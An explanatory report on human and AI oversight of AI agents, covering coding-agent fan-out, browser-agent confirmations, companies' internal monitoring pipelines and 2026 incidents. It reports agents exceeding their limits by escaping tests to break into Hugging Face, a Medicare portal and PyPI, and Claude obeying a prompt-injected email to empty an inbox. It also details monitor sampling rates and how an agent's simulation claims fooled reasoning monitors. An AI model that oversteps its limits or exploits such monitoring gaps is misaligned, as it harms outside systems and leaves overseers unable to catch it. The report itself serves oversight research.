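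A stopped agent can't do further damage, so the wait mainly reduces output, though it may also make people hurry. Developers told Long and colleagues that they sometimes found an agent waiting for an answer to a question nobody had noticed, and one described the delay as "wasting my agent's time".

Switching between agents takes time too. Someone who returns to a session has to remember what they asked for, what the agent has tried and why. If this takes *S* minutes per visit, then

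fan-out = *N* ÷ (*I* + *S*) + 1

If recalling what an agent was doing takes one minute, the person in the example can run four agents instead of six. The one-minute figure is invented, because Long and colleagues asked developers how burdensome switching was but didn't time it. Of the 16 developers who tested their tool, 14 had found switching mentally taxing, 15 had struggled to reconstruct an agent's decisions and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status. In an earlier interview, one developer "couldn't even remember" what they had told Copilot in another window.

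The rule also treats the agents' tasks as independent. Robots searching separate rooms may come close to this, but two coding agents can edit the same file. One interviewee who let agents overlap this way spent more time reconciling their changes than the tasks would have taken one after the other. Most of the developers therefore split their work so that agents edited different files, which takes some attention before any agent starts.

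Experiments with robots support the basic rule, within limits. Olsen and Wood report experiments that validated their equation and show that additional robots eventually add little in search tasks. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the amount of neglect a robot can tolerate to work out how its operator could use free time to manage other robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a group of robots, and their simulations suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, so the fan-out number is better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

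No published experiment appears to have tested the formula on coding agents. The closest test is Long and colleagues' trial of ParallelPilot, a dashboard that plans tasks, summarises each agent's progress and flags agents that need an answer. The 16 developers worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes each, once with the dashboard and once without. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of completed tasks rose from 4.2 to 5.7 out of six.

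However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. They also did not have to review or merge code in either condition, so the experiment left out much of the interaction time that limits how many agents a careful developer can run.

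## How closely do people watch agents that use a browser or a desktop?

Developers who run several coding agents can read, test and reject the code the agents produce. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight or tidy an inbox often cannot review the work before it takes effect, because the agent acts directly on a live account. There is also much less evidence on how closely people watch these agents than there is for coding agents. Companies publish detailed rules about when an agent must stop for its user, but very little about what users do when it stops.

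### Why clicks are harder to review than code

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks a computer-use agent to reorder 500 packaging boxes. The agent works through the supplier's website one screenshot and one action at a time. Some agents also read the page's code or its accessibility tree, the outline of buttons and labels that screen readers use (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, 2026).

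The owner is better placed to judge her order than a developer is to judge an unfamiliar command, because she knows how many boxes she wants and the basket shows her the number and the price. But she may be unable to judge a harder job, such as reconciling her invoices, a task that OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests. She also can't run a test on an order before placing it.

Before releasing its browser agent, Operator, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to set. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 troublesome errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: Operator sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

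Today's models probably make fewer such errors, but mistakes like the medication reminder are still hard to catch. The reminder looks like any other calendar entry, so the user might discover the mistake only after missing a dose. Operator also tended to read long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. It often got them wrong, and few people watching would notice one wrong character.

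The work is hard to review afterwards because there may be no list of changes. OpenAI warns that changes Codex makes through desktop apps may not appear in its review pane until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks them. Websites may also treat the agent's clicks as the user's own. The supplier's order history, for example, could show that the shop bought 500 boxes without showing that an agent chose them.

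### What do current products require of the user?

OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer. The agents in Anthropic's Chrome extension and Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* work in the user's own browser, and the agent Google describes in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* can work in either place. All four companies involve the user at certain points, but they differ in how much the agent may do while the user is away.

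| | Purchases and messages | Passwords and personal details | Watching the agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks before payments, bookings and other commitments | User types passwords into a secure form | Not required; continues after the user leaves |
| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | Cannot make purchases; an automatic check reviews other actions by default in the newer side panel | Asks before entering sensitive information | Advised for money, messages and important files |
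| Google: Gemini in Chrome | Asks the user to confirm sensitive steps | Can use saved passwords with permission | Not required in the remote browser, which continues with the device closed |
| Microsoft: Copilot in Edge | Asks for attention and supervision | User can take over the tab to enter them | Asks the user to monitor or take over on sites such as banking and email |

OpenAI used to have the strictest rule. On sites such as email services, Operator's *watch mode* paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept watch mode in an updated version of Operator (OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card*) and in the agent that replaced it (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*). OpenAI's Atlas browser also paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

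OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 (OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). It now directs users with browser tasks to products including the cloud browser, which keeps working after they close their computer or turn off their phone, so it can run unwatched. The cloud browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but OpenAI's instructions don't mention a pause when the user looks away.

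Watch mode detected some absences, but it could not confirm that anyone was reading the page. OpenAI could have counted how often watch mode paused the agent to estimate how closely users watched on sensitive sites, but it doesn't appear to have published such a count.

The cloud browser can also now do more while the user is away. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added sign-ins on 25 August 2026, shortly after its documentation had ruled them out. The user types the password into a form that hides it from the model, and the site then stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. The user therefore has to be present to sign in, but not for most of what the agent does in the account.

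Google has added some points where the user steps in and removed others. In April 2026, Google's instructions listed no step between the user submitting a request and the agent starting work. By July, Google had added a plan for the user to review first. But its personal agent, Gemini Spark, can now, with the user's permission, use accounts the user is signed in to and passwords saved in Chrome. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use your Chrome logins and saved passwords* presents this as a way to keep users from having to take over at every step.

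Some of Google's checks are more dependable than others. According to 9to5Google, Chrome compares each site with a fixed list and asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. For purchases and messages, Google promises only that the agent will "try to pause", so the user's chance to object depends on the model detecting that it is about to buy or send something.

When Anthropic first tested its Chrome extension, users had to confirm purchases, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic now prohibits Claude from making purchases in any mode, and from creating accounts or permanently deleting messages. But the newer side panel no longer shows users a plan to approve before Claude starts, and automatic approval is the default.

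Microsoft still asks people to watch the agent on higher-risk sites. Of the four rules, this is the closest to watch mode, but it is weaker because watch mode stops the agent when the user isn't watching. In a 2025 preview, Microsoft's agent could by default use only a curated list of sites and any others the user approved. Users could also choose to approve every site themselves (Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025)).

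### Desktop agents that work while the user is away

On a desktop, the main permission covers a whole application. Once the shop's owner lets Claude use her email app, it can click and type there without asking about each step. Anthropic warns that computer use in Cowork, its agent for office work, runs "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". There is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of an email link that opens in Chrome even though the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

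Anthropic blocks Claude from using investment and cryptocurrency apps by default and tells users to monitor its work, especially early on. But the product also makes it easy to leave Claude unmonitored, because on recent Macs it works in background windows so the user can do something else, and it continues if they step away. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced the feature together with a way to assign tasks from a phone.

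MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that Codex can use a Mac while it is locked and the screen is off, if the user has switched this feature on. Codex temporarily unlocks the computer but covers every display, and it locks the computer again if it detects keyboard or mouse input. These precautions protect against passers-by, but they also prevent the owner from watching the agent on the computer's own screen. OpenAI nevertheless advises Codex users to "stay present" for payments, passwords and security settings.

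People who want to watch can still choose a product that allows it. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and the agent see the same page. Much of the oversight that watch mode once provided now depends on users choosing such a product.

### How much can a confirmation catch?

If nobody watches the agent work, the request for confirmation may be the user's only chance to stop a mistake. It succeeds only if the agent asks and the user then notices what is wrong. Let *a* be the share of mistaken actions for which the agent asks first, and *d* the share of those mistakes that the user spots. Then

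share of mistakes stopped = *a* × *d*

OpenAI tested the first part on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, and the updated version asked in 94%, including every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If *a* is 92%, users would have to spot about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to approve to reduce the risk that much.

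That is far better than people have done in experiments. In Yan's simulated day of errands, participants who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Confirmations would stop about 55% of mistakes at that rate, and about 13% at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's paid testers. Neither experiment used real purchases, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. Still, the 90% figure better describes what confirmations could achieve with a nearly perfect user.

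The user also needs to see enough at that moment to catch a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and asks whether to delete them. It would send the same message if it had selected the wrong emails by accident, so the user has to check the accompanying screenshot. In July 2026, OpenAI's instructions for its cloud browser listed what to check before confirming, including the recipient, the item and the price. The current version omits that list but still advises users to check screenshots and confirmation requests.

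Attackers can cause some mistakes through *prompt injection*, in which a website or email contains instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. In one of Anthropic's early tests of Claude in Chrome, a fake email called for all messages to be deleted "for security reasons", and Claude emptied the inbox without asking. To stop it, a user would have had to be watching and step in within a few seconds. Anthropic has since added safeguards, but the test shows why requiring an agent to ask before it acts can't fully replace someone watching.

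Handing control to the user can also fail because of a technical fault. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over, but the reviewer couldn't because the interface had frozen.

### How often do people notice and step in?

Anthropic and the Stanford group have published interruption rates for coding agents from large samples of real work. No company appears to have published an equivalent rate for browser or desktop agents. The available studies contain more evidence about why people step in than about how many mistakes they miss.

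*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people intervened when an agent made an error or kept repeating a useless action. They also intervened when it ignored a requirement, such as a $100 price limit for shoes, or when a page failed to load properly. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly on tasks they had already repeated because of an earlier mistake. The study divides users into four groups, from those who mostly leave the agent alone to those who take over, so an average intervention rate would describe many users badly.

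A stuck agent and an overpriced pair of shoes are also fairly easy to notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) addresses the harder problem of finding the step that caused a bad result. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong town, its user may see the mistake at once but not know whether the agent misread the request or clicked the wrong search result, so they can't tell which of the agent's other bookings to check.

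Supervision can help people avoid traps on websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested dark patterns, designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a subscription box that is already ticked. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trap when they were supervising an agent, though this count doesn't measure how many traps they still missed. Participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other, so anyone following the plan closely may miss a click that departs from it.

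The same participants were happy to delegate routine steps but wanted to make important decisions themselves. They were frustrated when the agent chose between several reasonable options without asking. This can also be a safety problem, because a user who doesn't see the options may miss hidden terms attached to one of them.

People may not realise that their attention has slipped. In the 12 interviews about everyday AI use for *Looks Fine to Me*, participants could describe paying less attention but did not necessarily recognise it as it happened. The controlled experiment that followed, with 36 people, used programming tasks, so even a study that began with everyday use measured oversight in code. A reviewer of Claude's browser extension was aware of the lapse, admitting in TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* to "not watching the whole time" and worrying about being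 logged into an account without knowing it.

A test with planted errors would be easy to adapt to browser agents. People could book flights through an agent on a simulated website while researchers change the date on a few of the final confirmation pages. The researchers would then count how many people notice the wrong date and how often people reject correct bookings.

### What does Anthropic's 73% figure measure?

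Anthropic's study of agents that its customers build provides the broadest figure on human involvement. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This figure, like the study's others on human involvement, is Claude's inference and an upper bound, because a conversation can contain a message from a person who isn't steering the agent. For example, the agent's job may be to moderate that message.

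The 73% figure covers tool calls of every kind, not only computer use, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. It includes, for example, calls by an agent that looks up a customer's order in a database and never sees a screen. The share for browser agents alone could be well above or below 73%.

In the same sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher, because most tasks consist of many harmless actions. If every task took 125 actions and ended with a purchase that couldn't be cancelled, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, even though every task would include one. The share of tasks is more useful to someone deciding whether to watch an agent, but Anthropic could not calculate it from separate tool calls.

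### Agents that start work on their own

Always-on personal agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, can start work on a schedule or when a message arrives. Mainstream products offer similar functions. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* describes scheduled tasks that run in the cloud even when all the user's devices are offline. If such a task runs at six every morning while its owner sleeps, the owner gives it no attention as it runs and can only set limits beforehand and check the results later.

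Anthropic's sample includes some of this work. The kinds of tool call that Claude rated as most autonomous include monitoring email for urgent messages and automatically sending meeting reminders. Claude gave both an average risk rating of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Low ratings make sense for typical reminders, but an average is a poor measure of the risk from the rare one that goes to the wrong client.

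Chang and colleagues provide rare data on such an agent in daily use. They analysed 24 hours of records from three deployed applications, including an office agent similar to OpenClaw. This agent fetched at least one web page in 2,386 sessions, making 4,389 fetches in total. The median fetch took about 1.5 seconds, and fetching took up a median of 2.9% of the duration of these sessions. A session with a single fetch that matched both medians would have lasted about 50 seconds. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different sessions, but it suggests that many of these sessions would end before a user could respond to a notification.

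Chang and colleagues studied computing costs and don't report what started each session or whether anyone read the result. About a quarter of the web addresses accounted for 64% of the fetches. The repeated fetches could come from scheduled checks of the same page or from many people asking about the same thing.

Their figures on waiting come from a different application, a coding agent with 35,037 sessions. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight. Part of the paused time was spent waiting for a person to approve something or give the next instruction. A personal agent could pause for much longer, since its owner may not know that it has started, or it could never pause if it never asks its owner for anything.

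The companies that run these agents could measure attention by recording how long after each action the user next opened the conversation. If an agent sent an email at six and the user opened the conversation at nine, a mistake in the email would go unnoticed for at least three hours, unless someone else pointed it out.

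## How closely do AI companies watch the agents they run themselves?

AI companies run agents on their own code and research, sometimes with models they have not released. They can log every step the agents take, and they employ researchers who study how agents misbehave. At Anthropic, which has published detailed figures, AI models do nearly all the monitoring of these agents, and researchers read about 50 cases a week.

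### How much work is there to watch?

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer who read code for two hours a day in 2024 had to read 45 times as much in the same time, they would have under three minutes for each amount that used to take two hours.

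Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic says people supervised this work, but supervision could mean anything from checking every result to glancing at a final chart. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic held the 26% figure against the company, and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that it was ordinary business.

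At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, because a person can steer a change without writing any of it. If a single instruction counts as steering, a person could also have steered a change without reading it, so the 88% may include changes that no one read.

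### Who reads the logs at Anthropic?

Most of Anthropic's internal monitoring happens after an agent has acted, according to the company's April 2026 update on alignment risk. One AI monitor reads only the agent's responses, including its reasoning. It covers most employees and reads every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent programs, but only 5% of such responses from other tool-using agents.

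A second monitor also reads what came before each response, such as the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps. It reads everything the first monitor flags, plus a random 25% of the actions taken in common agent programs and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If each step is sampled independently, the random sample has a 94% chance of including at least one of ten actions by an agent in a common program, but only a 2% chance of including one of ten by an agent in a less common program.

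The second monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads. Another automated stage discards 95% of those flags, which leaves about one exchange in 2,000. A separate tool then summarises the most worrying cases for researchers, who read roughly 50 agent runs a week across both monitors. If each run took ten minutes to read, that would take one person about a day. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of runs in the update, so the share that people read is unknown. That share will shrink if agents take on more work and researchers keep reading about 50 runs a week.

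The filtering also removes some real problems. Anthropic once took five transcripts of bad behaviour written for an internal exercise and added them to a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the pipeline. In ordinary use, Claude twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later stage focuses on signs of catastrophic plans. Anthropic regularly changes these filters without measuring how many real problems the new versions miss.

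Employees may notice mistakes in other ways. In April, Anthropic still had people review code before it entered shared projects. This review covered most of the important code for building models but only some research code. Anthropic also argued that staff check Claude's work because they know how often it makes mistakes. But it said in the same update that it used its newest model, Mythos Preview, with "less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models.

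The April system did not cover training, which had its own monitors, or most evaluations, the tests that companies run on a model before release. Anthropic still kept logs of all its training runs and most evaluation runs so that someone could investigate later. By the end of August, it had extended the offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

Gaps in monitoring can last a long time if nobody checks that it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. These were contractor chats rather than agent runs, but the same kind of error could hide an agent's actions for just as long.

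### What is public about OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

The best figure for OpenAI comes from METR, which tested the company's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that traffic a person read, or how soon.

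METR also found weaknesses that agents could, in principle, have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. Even researchers with unusually deep access to OpenAI's systems could not narrow the estimate of coverage to less than a 19-point range.

Google took part in an earlier METR assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, together with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company privately described how it used and monitored agents. The companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, or quietly withdraw before approving its release, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The published summary gives no monitoring figures for Google DeepMind, including how much agent activity the company screens or how much reaches a person.

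Considering the four companies together, METR judged that their agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that within months such deployments would become much harder to stop.

Readers can't rank the companies on figures like these because OpenAI's range describes traffic eligible for monitoring, while Anthropic says its set-up covers "the majority of agentic usage". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that companies don't publish standardised claims about risk that others could verify or disprove.

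### How long did the 2026 incidents go unnoticed?

Several times in 2026, agents reached real outside systems they had no permission to enter. The dates roughly show how closely anyone was watching.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | By 21 July at the latest | Public disclosure on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent at a Medicare portal | June | By September at the latest | Australian government told in September |
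| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | Affected organisations from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| A fourth incident in Anthropic's tests | January | August | Public on 9 September |

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within three weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Any monitoring in place did not stop them before they reached another company's systems. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials, and that the company said on 18 August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

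The delay was longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These dates show only how long the government was unaware of the breach, and OpenAI may have known much sooner.

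Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a fuller timeline. Anthropic says it began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier.

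All the tests came from an outside partner, Irregular. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The runs behind the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person checking in once a working day would have had a chance to stop some of them.

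Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after roughly an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, but 15 real systems had already run it.

The first search also missed an incident from January. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Staff found this set, which included the incident, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

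Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, not an alert from its own monitors. It already had the logs it needed and found three incidents within a day of starting, so the months of delay were due more to a lack of attention than to difficulty recognising the problem.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's failure to notice agents breaking into real systems weakens its wider claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He asks why anyone should trust the company to notice something subtler. The comparison is a little unfair, since the monitors in Anthropic's claim read internal work and the break-ins happened during tests in a partner's environment. But Anthropic concedes that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and good coverage of everyday coding doesn't help much if the most dangerous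 tasks run elsewhere.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". The previous rating was "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. (A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions or values it is supposed to follow.)

METR published its assessment of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently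 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This judgement rests on limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight", so they assessed the company's account of its monitors, not the monitors themselves. Outsiders can't check the withheld examples. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Its feedback led to minor clarifications and minor changes to wording and method, but didn't change any conclusion.

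A company is more likely to overstate how good its monitoring is than to understate it. METR thought less of the monitoring after getting the fuller account, which is a good reason to think the public figures are optimistic, though it doesn't show by how much. METR should learn more from its separate investigation of the four incidents, for which Anthropic has granted it access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

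### Can AI monitors do the reading?

The case for leaving most of the reading to AI is strong. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts after the incidents, and a person working full time would need about 77 years to read them at one minute each. Claude also found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the scan worked. In everyday use, Anthropic's pipeline found several of the most dangerous actions Mythos Preview took, along with cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

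But an agent's explanations can mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, and Claude Code's automated check would have blocked two of the three. A set of monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident because the agent insisted it was in a simulation, which led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Claude Code's check is harder to mislead this way because it never receives the agent's explanations.

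These tests also favour the new monitors, because Anthropic built the live ones after it knew what had gone wrong, and the next incident may be different.

People can make the same mistake as the monitors. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, after testing how Claude behaved when researchers changed the evidence it saw, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless. It admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Staff had the full logs in July, but they needed experiments to learn how far they could trust Claude's account.

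### How often do people act on an alert?

Anthropic's April update describes how the company responds to monitors' alerts, but not how often. Staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal chat system, then decide how much effort to spend on it. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear way of leading to a major incident. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned behaviour or lead to a fix.

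The test with five planted transcripts measured only whether the transcripts got through the filters. Anthropic could extend it by recording whether the researcher who receives each transcript escalates it, and after how many hours.

There is some evidence from training that people dismiss correct alerts. Models practise on tasks called training environments, and a badly built one can reward cheating. Anthropic uses AI monitors to flag such environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

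Those reviewers were judging practice tasks rather than an agent's live actions, but anyone who reviews alerts about rare events faces a similar temptation. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 contains a serious problem, and the monitor catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of all traffic. It then flags 1,000 of every 100,000 exchanges. If the next stage discards 95% of the flags but keeps 80% of the real problems, 50 flags remain, of which an average of 0.72, or about one in 70, are real, so a researcher who dismissed every case unread would be right almost 99% of the time.

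Since the July incidents, Anthropic has made part of the response automatic. When a new classifier detects an agent trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to use monitors that end a run and notify someone if the agent goes beyond the agreed limits. The agent then stops even if nobody sees the alert right away, but people still have to work out why it went wrong. Anthropic took another six weeks to correct its first explanation of the July incidents.

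## Why does watching fade when a machine is usually right?

Some of Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Since the 1940s, psychologists have recorded similar lapses in people who watched radar screens, supervised automated cockpits and searched X-ray images. Their experiments point to three separate effects, which discussions of AI oversight often treat as one.

| Effect | The person's situation | What goes wrong | Equivalent with an agent |
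|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Watches continuously for a rare signal | Misses more signals as the watch goes on | Following every step of a 40-minute run |
| Complacency | Has other work to do while a reliable machine runs | Checks the machine too seldom | Answering email while the agent edits files |
| Rare-target misses | Examines items one at a time, at their own pace | Stops searching too soon or assumes a doubtful item is harmless | Reviewing a hundred pull requests, one of which has a serious flaw |

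A rest break can restore a tired watcher, but it does nothing for someone who is neglecting the agent to answer email.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed German submarines that showed on their screens, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test he designed, in which participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, and participants had to report each skip.

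Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A half-hour break fully restored it. Some participants had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. They improved sharply, but the interruption may have helped more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that simply urging people to be attentive had no effect.

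Other laboratories have found the same pattern many times. The review shows curves from three of them, each using about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. According to the National Academies, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets as a watch goes on.

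Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling signals from everything else, start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop attending for a few seconds at a time. Many studies have found that people become more reluctant to report a signal without becoming less able to recognise it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent analyses consistently link the decline to this reluctance and to lapses in attention, but not to a reduced ability to recognise signals. So a developer half an hour into an agent's run can probably still recognise a dangerous command if she looks at it.

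For agents, this effect matters mainly in the few long turns that take up much of their running time, because most turns end within a minute, long before detection would normally decline. Unlike a skipped step on Mackworth's clock, a command stays in the log, so someone who looks away can scroll back to it, but by then it has run.

Other differences make an agent harder to watch. People detect fewer signals when harmless events go by faster, and an agent can produce text several times faster than most people read. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, ran an experiment with a screen more like an agent's. For two hours, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for a particular change in the letters and numbers beside 16 moving targets. They took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

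### What if the watcher has other work?

Few people watch an agent and do nothing else. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who had to divide their attention. Over two experiments, 40 people ran a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

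For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed roughly a third of its failures, while those whose routine kept changing noticed about four-fifths. Tiredness can't explain this difference, since both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time.

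When other participants had only the monitoring to do, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. Monitoring therefore seems to fade only when people have other work to do at the same time. This may also explain why an earlier FAA experiment found no complacency among people who monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid, since monitoring was their main job.

*Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, but complacency persisted. Moving an agent's window to the middle of a developer's screen may therefore do little to improve her monitoring if she is busy with something else.

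In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also examined *automation bias*, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine didn't warn them. Experts and teams show this bias too, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

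Letting people see an automatic aid fail during training seems to reduce complacency. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information they needed to verify its advice. Practice with a machine that always works teaches people to trust it, so the benefit probably comes from what happens during practice rather than how long it lasts.

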